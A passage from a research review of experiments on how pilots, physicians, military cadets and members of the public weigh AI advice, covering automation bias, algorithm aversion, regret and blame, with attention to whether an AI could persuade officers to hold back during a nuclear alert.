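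The physicians disliked the lists, and 23 of those who received them wrote that they would rather know what to do than what not to do. An adviser that only objects may have the same problem in other fields, because it rules out an option without helping the decision-maker choose among the rest.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

An AI can also help without recommending anything. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, argue that researchers have focused too much on whether people accept or reject an AI's recommendation. They treat an AI display as a set of cues, each of which may influence a different step in someone's reasoning. A cue might highlight an unusual feature of a case, show what other doctors did with similar patients, or estimate the risk of a plan the doctor is considering.

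Researchers designed eight kinds of cue for sepsis treatment, interviewed and observed six intensive-care teams, and asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they used the cues on complex cases. Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions in the evidence, some led them to consider alternatives, and some led them to prefer a particular plan. Physicians found a cue useful when it fitted the decision they were working on and added something they did not already know. Thinking aloud can reveal how physicians use information, but it may also make them more careful than usual. A study of this size cannot establish whether the cues improve decisions.

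Sankaran wanted a similar cue for a nuclear alert, one that would help resolve contradictions. The sepsis experiment suggests that less prescriptive advice is not always safer. Physicians who were shown several options chose one of them more often than unaided physicians did (38.5% compared with 15.6%), although the experiment's designers had expected the options to make them think more independently. Some complained of confusion when the AI presented opposing plans with similar confidence. A single clear recommendation left physicians more attention for the patient.

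### Radiologists and evidence they already have

A doctor who resists an AI may still use it badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professional radiologists with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without background information about the patient. The AI estimated how likely various diseases were, so its advice could make a disease seem more or less likely. The background information improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not reliably improve them.

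The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal judge who updates by Bayes' rule. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they treated it as independent even though they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. The first mistake makes a radiologist adjust too little and the second makes them adjust too much, so the two partly offset each other. A radiologist who made both could have a reasonable average weight of advice and still be wrong in most individual cases.

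Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI alone. Amin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in theory for cases where the overlap between judge and AI is high. A president cannot hand the decision to an AI, so the practical lesson for nuclear warning is to tell people which data the AI and the sensors share.

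Other radiologists trusted AI too much. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI recommendations on mammograms significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI. Medicine therefore has examples of both too little and too much trust, sometimes within the same specialty.

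### Why pilots followed more readily than physicians

Even so, nearly all the pilots obeyed a false message, while the sepsis physicians adopted the AI's recommended plan about a quarter of the time.

One difference between the tasks is time pressure. An engine fire or a real collision warning demands an immediate response. In Skitka's flight task, participants had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge in the red. The physicians had no deadline and took a median of 106 seconds per case to choose a plan for the next four hours.

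The pilots also had to fly an aircraft while they considered the message, whereas the physicians had only one case to consider. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in medical tasks that people performed one at a time, such as reading electrocardiograms.

Checking also took the physicians less effort. The written case included the patient's history and test results, whereas a pilot had to look at other instruments and work out whether they agreed with the message. In Skitka's scenarios, automation bias disappeared once the gauge readings were in plain view, which suggests that this difference matters a lot.

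Another difference is who is responsible for the judgment. Detecting a fire is the alerting system's job, so a pilot who has been attending to something else may suppose that they missed something, not that the system is wrong. Physicians, however, are responsible for choosing a treatment, and experts have their own reasons to weigh against a recommendation. More than three-quarters of the participants in the sepsis experiment rated themselves as experts in treating the condition.

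None of these studies compared pilots and physicians on the same task, and the machines differed at least as much as the people. Pilots spend their careers with warning systems that are usually right, so obeying them is a sensible habit, and the experimenters exploited it. The physicians were using an unfamiliar AI on cases chosen for their complexity, and its single recommendation was often poor. They also had at least 14 plans to choose from, so agreement with any one plan was less likely than when pilots chose whether to shut off an engine.

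Officers handling a missile alert would face the same deadline and workload as the pilots. They too would have trained for years with a warning system designed to detect the threat. An AI that contradicted that system would be like the five other fire indicators, which every pilot could use but almost none did.

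## Military and nuclear decision experiments

Studies of pilots and physicians provide only indirect evidence of how people would weigh an AI's warning in a military crisis. Researchers have recently begun to test soldiers and officer cadets, along with members of the public doing military tasks. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, people usually gave up their own judgment when a robot contradicted it, while in another, an AI's labels made no detectable difference to whether trainee officers fired. The AI in these experiments mostly recommended an attack or took a side at random, so they provide much less evidence about how people respond to advice to hold back.

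### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of a military aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, participants identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In about nine rounds out of ten, an adviser then gave an opinion and participants could change their initial answer. The adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

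Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Random advice contradicts people only about half the time, so they may have switched in almost half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed. They had little reason to keep their first answers, since they averaged 2.65 correct out of five in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than guessing. People who got every practice round right changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with over 25% for people who got none right.

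Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined people's knowledge of AI and their familiarity and experience with it into an index. The predicted switching rate after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. They interpret the results to mean that people with no background in AI are slightly averse to it, people with a little rely on it too much, and people with a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

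The switching rates alone do not support the last part of that reading, because the people who knew most about AI switched least, which could equally reflect aversion to AI. The direction of their switches is better evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

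Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They report switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in their summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in their main comparison, and do not explain the discrepancy. On either measure, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

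The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The public changed between 11% and 12% in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but the cadets' only evidence of testing was a sentence on a screen, and the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An exaggerated account of an AI's testing would presumably have swayed the cadets too.

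Kahn and colleagues also counted mistakes in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

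Kahn and colleagues conclude that both the public and the cadets were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The counts behind the table cast doubt on this. They say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, which should be about half of the rounds with AI advice. But their total for the public, 1,592 rounds, is almost exactly the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, AI advice in 45% of them), and the same is true for the cadets. The totals therefore seem to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the participant had nothing to change. The figures for wrong advice are more informative, and they favour the cadets.

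The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. They still did better after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time people had more experience with AI.

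The main analyses in both papers combine advice that an aircraft is friendly, which is a reason to hold fire, with advice that it is an enemy, which is a reason to shoot. They therefore do not show whether people are more easily persuaded to call off an attack than to launch one.

### A robot that contradicted people's memory

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, gave its own opinion, which agreed or disagreed with theirs at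 random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their decision about whether to fire contradicted their original identification 61.9% of the time. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Their initial identifications were correct 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. They resisted the robot somewhat more when they were right. If they had reversed equally often whether right or wrong, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%.

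The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. People who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answer, which suggests that they believed it and were not merely being polite. Participants were also more likely to reverse when they were unsure. Those who kept their answer had started out 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who reversed. The people who reversed were no more confident in their new answer than they had been in their first.

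Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust because the advice was random. But participants could not have known that, and someone who is only half sure has good reason to listen to a second opinion. The experiment still shows how much damage a bad adviser can do when people cannot check its advice and never learn the outcome.

### Labels on a video

An Australian experiment had the opposite result. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 trainee officers, most in their third year at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each officer watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds while controlling a simulated remote weapon that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each scene, a stranger appeared with a gun or a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and the officers were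 to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, which could be right or wrong, and others had none.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether officers made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues think the officers trusted what they could see for themselves. They had also told the officers that the labels might be wrong, which they say may have led some to ignore the labels.

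The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect because the 81 officers made fewer than 1,000 decisions in total, which the researchers split into four separate analyses. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. If the researchers used a standard logit model, their estimates for the clearer version of these clips imply that officers shot the stranger about 93% of the time when the object was a rifle and about 71% of the time when it was a camera.

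If those camera clips were evenly divided among the three kinds of label, the standard errors imply that officers who saw correct labels could have been anywhere from roughly 12 percentage points less accurate to 18 points more accurate than officers who saw incorrect ones. The experiment therefore could not rule out a ten-point improvement, which would be valuable in a real weapon system. In the clear version of the other set of clips, officers were right about 95% of the time, so correct labels could have improved their accuracy only slightly.

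The result makes an effect as large as the robot's unlikely, at least when people can watch the scene themselves, but it does not show that trainee officers ignore AI.

### Intelligence for a strike

Officers who approve strikes often cannot see the target and depend on intelligence from others. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied this situation in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the question behind the project, which is whether officers defer to AI-generated intelligence because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and uncertainty about who answers for its errors.

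Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system used in military targeting, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, but more detailed information closed the gap.

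This design has an advantage over most of the others because a general reluctance to kill would reduce approvals whatever the source, so the difference between the two groups reflects what people thought of the AI. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias. This is true in that participants did not favour the AI over human officers, but they may still have approved both kinds of strike too readily.

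The larger gap at high collateral damage seems to support the claim that people become more averse to algorithms as the stakes rise, but a constant, mild distrust could also produce it. Suppose an officer is 90% sure of a target identified by human analysts and 80% sure of one identified by the AI. If a strike that endangers few civilians requires 60% certainty, the officer will approve it in both cases. If a strike that endangers many requires 85%, the officer will approve it only when the analysts identified the target. The officer distrusts the AI equally in both situations, but this changes the decision only when the required certainty is high.

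The effect of more detail fits Yaniv's idea that people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it. A reader's comment at Schneier on Security describes the detail as three items of source data, which participants saw only in the second experiment. If so, other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to the effect. Closing the gap also does not necessarily improve decisions, since supporting details can make a mistaken target look convincing.

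### A nuclear crisis with reassuring indicators

The experiment closest to a nuclear alert reverses the situation Sankaran had in mind. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis in which 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the probability of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. The indicators ranged from reassuring ("no abnormalities") to alarming (a sudden near-silence in enemy communications).

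Some participants had only the indicators. Others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, although Tao had written it. The first four crises served as training, and participants learned after each one whether North Korea had launched. One group saw AI assessments that were roughly right all four times, while another saw one failure, an unreasonably high risk assessment in a plainly low-risk crisis.

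In the fifth crisis, the indicators were not especially alarming, but the AI put the probability of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been right four times | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

These percentages would fit 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people launching. With numbers that small, the true increase from a reliable AI, measured here at 23 percentage points, could be anywhere from about 5 to 41.

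The people who launched had probably adopted the AI's view almost completely. Across the experiment, people tended to launch once they thought the probability of an enemy launch was above about 61%. If a participant estimated that probability at 20% from the indicators in the fifth crisis, they would pass 61% only if they moved at least 87% of the way to the AI's estimate of 67%, a weight of advice of 0.87. The average in estimation experiments is far lower, at 0.39, although some people may have obeyed the recommendation to strike without revising their estimate that much.

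How wrong participants were to defer to the AI depends on what it could add. Its assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so it had no new information. But a good analyst can get more out of the same data than a beginner can, and 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Some deference was reasonable after four correct assessments, but they did not justify starting a nuclear war.

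The design's most serious gap, as Tao acknowledges, is that no group received advice from a human. A trusted human analyst with the same record might have persuaded as many people to launch, or more. The result is therefore good evidence that a reliable adviser can lead people to act against their own reading of the instruments, but it only weakly supports the claim that they defer to machines in particular.

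Only one crisis tested the effect, and a survey is very unlike a command post. According to Tao, the effect could be weaker in reality because real decision-makers would be more vigilant and may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public. But it could also be stronger, because they would be under much more stress, might face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and could have years of good experience with the AI instead of four crises.

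### After seeing the AI fail

A single failure in training seems to have eliminated the AI's influence. Participants who had seen the AI fail launched strikes about as often as the group without AI, and their estimates of the risk were not significantly higher. Dietvorst and colleagues treated such a loss of trust as a bias because their model still made the better forecasts, but in Tao's simulation it prevented nuclear strikes.

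Tao recommends training nuclear operators with simulated failures, but calls the evidence tentative. The main difficulty is that the AI made the same kind of mistake in training and in the test, giving an alarming assessment of a crisis that did not look alarming. Participants may have learned to recognise that particular error. Nobody tested whether they also got better at spotting other kinds.

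Tao also did not test how much harm the failure would do when the AI was right. Someone who has learned to dismiss the AI's alarms will also dismiss a true one. To find out whether training makes people better at judging the alarms or only more likely to dismiss them, an experiment would need another crisis in which the AI correctly detected a danger that the visible indicators did not show.

An AI that urges restraint would make the corresponding error if it reassured officers during a real attack. Showing officers that error in training would probably do more to make them ignore the AI's reassurance than showing them a false alarm like the one Tao used, because people tend to judge a machine's warnings and its silences separately.

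### Why some people followed and others did not

These experiments conflict partly because the researchers made different comparisons. The Israeli team compared an AI with human officers, while Tao compared an AI with no adviser. Both results could be true of the same people. Suppose 9% of a group would strike without advice, 31% on an AI's recommendation and 40% on a human's. A researcher comparing the AI with the human would report aversion to algorithms, while one comparing the AI with no advice would report too much reliance on them.

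How much people could see for themselves explains much of the remaining difference between the experiments. Holbrook's participants had only the memory of a briefly shown image, and they usually gave in to the robot. The Australian officers could watch the stranger for several seconds, and the labels had little effect. These experiments differ in many other ways, but Horowitz and Kahn found the same pattern within one task. Participants switched more often in the harder rounds (by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice) and less often if they had done well in practice.

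Seeing the evidence does not always protect people. Tao's participants could read all 25 indicators, and nearly a third of those with a reliable AI still launched. Most officers can recognise a rifle at a glance, but 25 indicators have to be interpreted, and people may suppose that the AI is better at this. A nuclear alert resembles Tao's task more than the Australian one in this respect, because a president cannot look at the missiles.

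People depend less on an adviser when they have strong evidence of their own. In the Israeli experiments, participants were more willing to act on what the AI told them when they could also see its sources.

People also respond to information about the adviser's reliability, but to some kinds more than others. In Tao's experiment, seeing the AI fail once cancelled its influence. A sentence about testing nearly doubled the cadets' switching rate, though from a low level. A general warning that the robot could make mistakes did little to stop Holbrook's participants from following it. The Australian officers had a similar warning and ignored the labels, but they also had a better view of the scene, so the warning may not have been the reason.

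The cadets, the Australian officers and the Israeli personnel all resisted AI more than the civilians did, but *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about attributing this to military training. In that study, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice.

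The assistant first advised the cadets to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians. After this advice, 49% of cadets with a robot assistant and 48% of those with a human one changed their choice. The assistant then advised them to protect civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

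These cadets were swayed as easily as many civilians, and a familiar robot swayed them as much as a familiar human did. The dilemma had no correct answer to check their choices against. There was also no control group that answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice because they took being asked again as a hint that they should.

### Advice to hold back

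None of these experiments had an AI urge restraint while the other indicators pointed to an attack. The table shows which way the advice pointed.

| Experiment | Who received the advice | Their other evidence | Direction of the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Brief view of an aircraft | "Friend" or "enemy" at random | 23% of answers changed |
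| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets, compared with 702 members of the public | Brief view of an aircraft | "Friend" or "enemy" at random | Cadets switched a little over half as often |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people | Memory of a brief image | "Enemy" or "civilian", disagreeing at random | 58% of identifications reversed after disagreement |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Filmed scene | Labels that could suggest a threat or none | No detectable effect |
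| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Information about a proposed strike | Toward a strike | Fewer approvals than with human intelligence |
| Tao | 113 people, mostly without expertise | 25 indicators, not alarming | Toward a nuclear strike | 31% launched, against 9% without AI |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US military cadets | None (a moral dilemma) | Toward fewest deaths, then toward protecting civilians | About half changed after the first advice |

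Holbrook and colleagues come closest to testing advice not to fire. When a participant had identified an enemy and the robot disagreed, the robot was in effect advising them not to fire. Compared with participants who had first identified civilians, those who had first identified an enemy had about 1.6 times the odds of changing their identification and about 2.1 times the odds of making a firing decision that contradicted their first identification. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation.

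This result is encouraging for an AI that urges restraint, but the experiment was very different from a nuclear alert. The only evidence participants had against the robot was their own shaky memory, with no sensors or colleagues to support it. The instructions also put more emphasis on the risk of killing children by mistake than on the danger of letting an enemy go. The estimates also include rounds in which the robot agreed with the participant. In those rounds, some participants may have identified an enemy, heard the robot confirm it, and still declined to fire because they were reluctant to kill, not because of the robot's advice.

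The Australian experiment also came close to testing advice that contradicts other evidence. Officers usually shot the stranger with the camera, so a label that correctly identified the camera gave them a reason to hold fire when the scene had alarmed them. Dobos and colleagues did not report the effect of labels in those clips separately. Their data may show whether officers heeded these labels, though 81 officers would again be too few to detect a modest effect.

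Tao's result may also be hopeful. If an AI can persuade nearly a third of people to start a nuclear war despite reassuring indicators, persuading them not to start one might seem easy. A simple calculation gives this some support. Suppose alarming indicators lead someone to put the probability of an attack at 90%, while an AI puts it at 10%. If that person would launch above 61%, a weight of advice of 0.37 is enough to stop them, whereas the person in the earlier example needed a weight of 0.87 to launch. The difference comes entirely from where the estimates lie relative to the threshold. It would shrink or disappear if the person were nearly certain of an attack or would launch at a much lower probability.

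In Tao's experiment, the AI was also the most alarming source, so participants may have been responding to the alarm rather than to the AI. Skitka's students seem to have done this when they shut down an imaginary reactor regardless of which source reported the problem. If alarms persuade people, then in a real alert the sensors would have an advantage over an AI that called the alarm false. Kahn and colleagues mention one case outside the laboratory in which people rejected this kind of reassurance, involving the crew of the USS Vincennes in 1988.

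The Israeli result is equally hard to extend to cases where the AI advises against a strike, because it could reflect either a general distrust of the AI or an objection only to killing on its recommendation. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by having the AI and the human officers each recommend against some strikes that the rest of the intelligence supported.

Tao's design would need only a few changes to test Sankaran's proposal. In the final crisis, the indicators would be alarming, but the adviser would report that no attack was coming and recommend waiting. Some participants would hear this from an AI and others from a human analyst with the same track record. The adviser would have to be wrong in half of the cases, because otherwise a group that always waited would look the same as one that could tell when to trust the adviser.

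## Vignette studies of conflicting warnings, regret and blame

Researchers have also used vignette studies to examine conflicts between an AI and other sources. Participants read about an imagined case and say what they would do, or whom they would blame for the outcome. Their answers have no real consequences for them, so these studies are weak evidence about behaviour. But a few do vary whether the AI's estimate of the risk is higher or lower than the human's.

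### When a government and an AI disagree about a disaster

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted the government's warnings more than an AI's. When both sources gave the same warning, people trusted it more and were more inclined to protect themselves. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the higher warning, partly because of *anticipated regret*, the regret they expected to feel if their choice turned out badly.

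When one forecast gives a high chance of a flood and another gives a low one, people lean toward the higher warning. They find it much more painful to imagine staying and losing their family, knowing they had been warned, than evacuating for nothing and losing a night at home.

If the AI gives the higher warning, regret makes people more inclined to follow it and may make up for their lower trust in it, but if the government gives the higher warning, both regret and trust make people less inclined to follow the AI. An AI may therefore have some influence when it raises an alarm and very little when it calls an official alarm exaggerated, as Sankaran's algorithm would.

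Following the higher warning is often sensible. Evacuating does much less harm than drowning, so leaving is worthwhile even when the probability of a flood is fairly low. By contrast, a nuclear launch would do enormous harm if the warning were false, and a president who imagined starting a nuclear war by mistake might expect to regret that more than anything. But at lower levels of the chain of command, the choice is more like deciding whether to evacuate. Officers can expect someone else to check a doubtful alert they pass on, but if they stop a real one, nobody will correct the mistake. Anticipated regret would then push each officer to pass the alert on, whatever the AI reported.

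A second warning that agrees with the first may add little. In *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 619 respondents in China warnings from an AI, from experts or from both. Each source increased disaster preparedness, but the two together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers attribute this to information fatigue. Respondents may also have assumed that the AI and the experts were using the same data, in which case the second warning deserved less weight.

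### An AI that is less worried than the doctor

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) tested disagreement in both directions. The study asked 1,606 US adults to imagine a lung scan that showed a small nodule. A radiologist, and in most versions an AI, rated the risk of cancer as low (1–2%) or medium (5–15%). A low rating came with a recommendation for another scan in six months, and a medium rating came with a recommendation for more testing immediately. Participants then chose between these two options.

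| Radiologist's rating | AI's rating | Participants who chose immediate testing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No AI | 37% |
| Low | Low | 37% |
| Low | Medium | 52% |
| Medium | Low | 64% |

When the radiologist's risk estimate was low, a higher estimate from the AI raised the share of people choosing immediate testing by 15 percentage points, while a similarly low one made no difference. When the two disagreed, most people chose the test whichever gave the higher estimate, as the regret account predicts, though more did so when the higher estimate came from the radiologist.

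The last row comes closest to the case of an AI that urges restraint, but it is hard to interpret because no group heard a medium rating from a radiologist alone. The AI's reassurance dissuaded a fair number of people if 80% of such a group would have chosen immediate testing, but had no effect if 64% would have.

Participants also agreed less with the recommendation when the radiologist was less worried than the AI (4.0 on a six-point scale, against about 4.6 in the other versions), and they were less likely to recommend that radiologist to friends. Ratings did not drop in this way when the radiologist was more worried than the AI. Even participants who generally prefer to avoid medical intervention did not agree with the less worried radiologist significantly more than neutral participants did.

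These answers look very different from those people give to a general question. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, researchers asked 229 patients whose diagnosis should prevail if a physician and an AI disagreed. Two-thirds said the physician's and only 2.6% the AI's, with most of the others undecided. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of the students sided with the physician, even against a well-tested and accurate AI. Yet about half of Madanay's participants chose the test that the AI recommended and the radiologist did not. Many would have wanted the test anyway, but the general question also leaves out whether the physician or the AI gives the more serious assessment, and that seems to matter a great deal.

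*When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (Pal, Chua and Banerjee, 2025) presented 804 people with contradictory investment advice from an algorithm and a human expert. Participants intended to follow the type of adviser they liked. Those more willing to take risks intended more strongly to follow both, which probably reflects a general readiness to invest, since nobody can follow two contradictory recommendations.

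### Blame for overriding an AI

People also have to consider how others will judge them afterwards. An AI's advice changes that judgment because it gives critics an obvious alternative to what the person did. If a doctor overrides an AI and the patient is harmed, a jury can easily imagine that the patient would have recovered if the doctor had followed its advice.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had failed to notice bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

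Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think of AI as infallible. Consistent with this, participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rates. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when they knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong.

How a doctor uses the AI also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overrode an AI's correct alarm. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. An officer might get similar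 protection by recording an assessment before seeing the AI's. But people tend to stay close to their first estimates, so the officer might then give the AI's advice too little weight.

Grayson Baird, a co-author, warns that radiologists have reason to defer to the AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." As a result, patients go through unnecessary tests. In this case the AI's reading is more alarming than the radiologist's, so fear of blame and anticipated regret both favour following its advice.

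### The four combinations

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had a representative sample of 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. In different versions, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and her physician accepted or rejected the advice. A physician who rejected one dose gave the other. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher rating meant less blame.

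In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples from the United States and Germany, including 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions carry more weight there than a jury's would.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
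|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups were hardest on the physician who rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants in 2020 judged accepting it slightly less harshly than rejecting it, but Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference in any of their samples. Following the AI therefore seems to spare a physician much of the blame for an unusual treatment. Among the US public, the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 in three years.

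Tobia and colleagues point out that physicians who rejected the advice had turned down a correct recommendation, while those who accepted it had followed a wrong one. Participants may have been punishing the failure to follow good advice more than disobedience to a machine. The same would be true for a commander choosing between launching and waiting, because overriding the AI turns out badly only if the AI was right.

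*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that a clinician may be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. It cites a report that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor.

### Would a commander be blamed more for acting or for waiting?

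No experiment has tested this with a missile alert, and the medical results differ. An AI that calls an alert false while the sensors and procedures indicate an attack is giving nonstandard advice. If Tacconelli's results apply here, people would judge a commander about equally for wrongly following that advice and for wrongly rejecting it. The brain-bleed study suggests that they would judge wrongly rejecting it more harshly.

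Blame affects how sure a commander would want to be before acting, because it changes how bad each mistake would be for them personally. Suppose, for illustration, that the shares siding with the patient in the brain-bleed study measure how much blame a commander would expect. Without an AI, wrongly acting and wrongly waiting would each bring 56 units of blame, so a commander concerned only with blame would act if an attack seemed more than 50% likely. If an AI advises waiting, wrongly acting would bring 75 units and wrongly waiting 50. The commander would then want to be 60% sure, so the AI's advice would make them more cautious even if they didn't believe it.

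This probably makes the AI's position look better than it is. The radiologist's mistake in every version was missing an illness, whereas a commander who wrongly waits loses their own country's forces or cities after the sensors gave a warning. Their superiors may consider that far worse than trusting the sensors. Tobia's unusual dose was also the higher one, so the AI's nonstandard advice was always to give the more drastic treatment. Jurors might be less forgiving of a doctor who withheld a standard treatment on an AI's advice.

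A commander who correctly waits may also get no credit. If no missiles arrive, critics can say that someone would have caught the error anyway. A president deciding whether to start a nuclear war has little reason to think about a lawsuit. Fear of blame is more likely to affect the officers who decide whether to pass on an alert.

### Why people hesitate to warn

A human adviser also has a reputation to protect. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expect blame if nothing happens.

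In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a new virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could recommend a $10 billion vaccine programme, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Half were asked to imagine warning under their own names and half anonymously, and both groups were assured that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in public and 5.25 anonymously. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in public and 2.90 anonymously.

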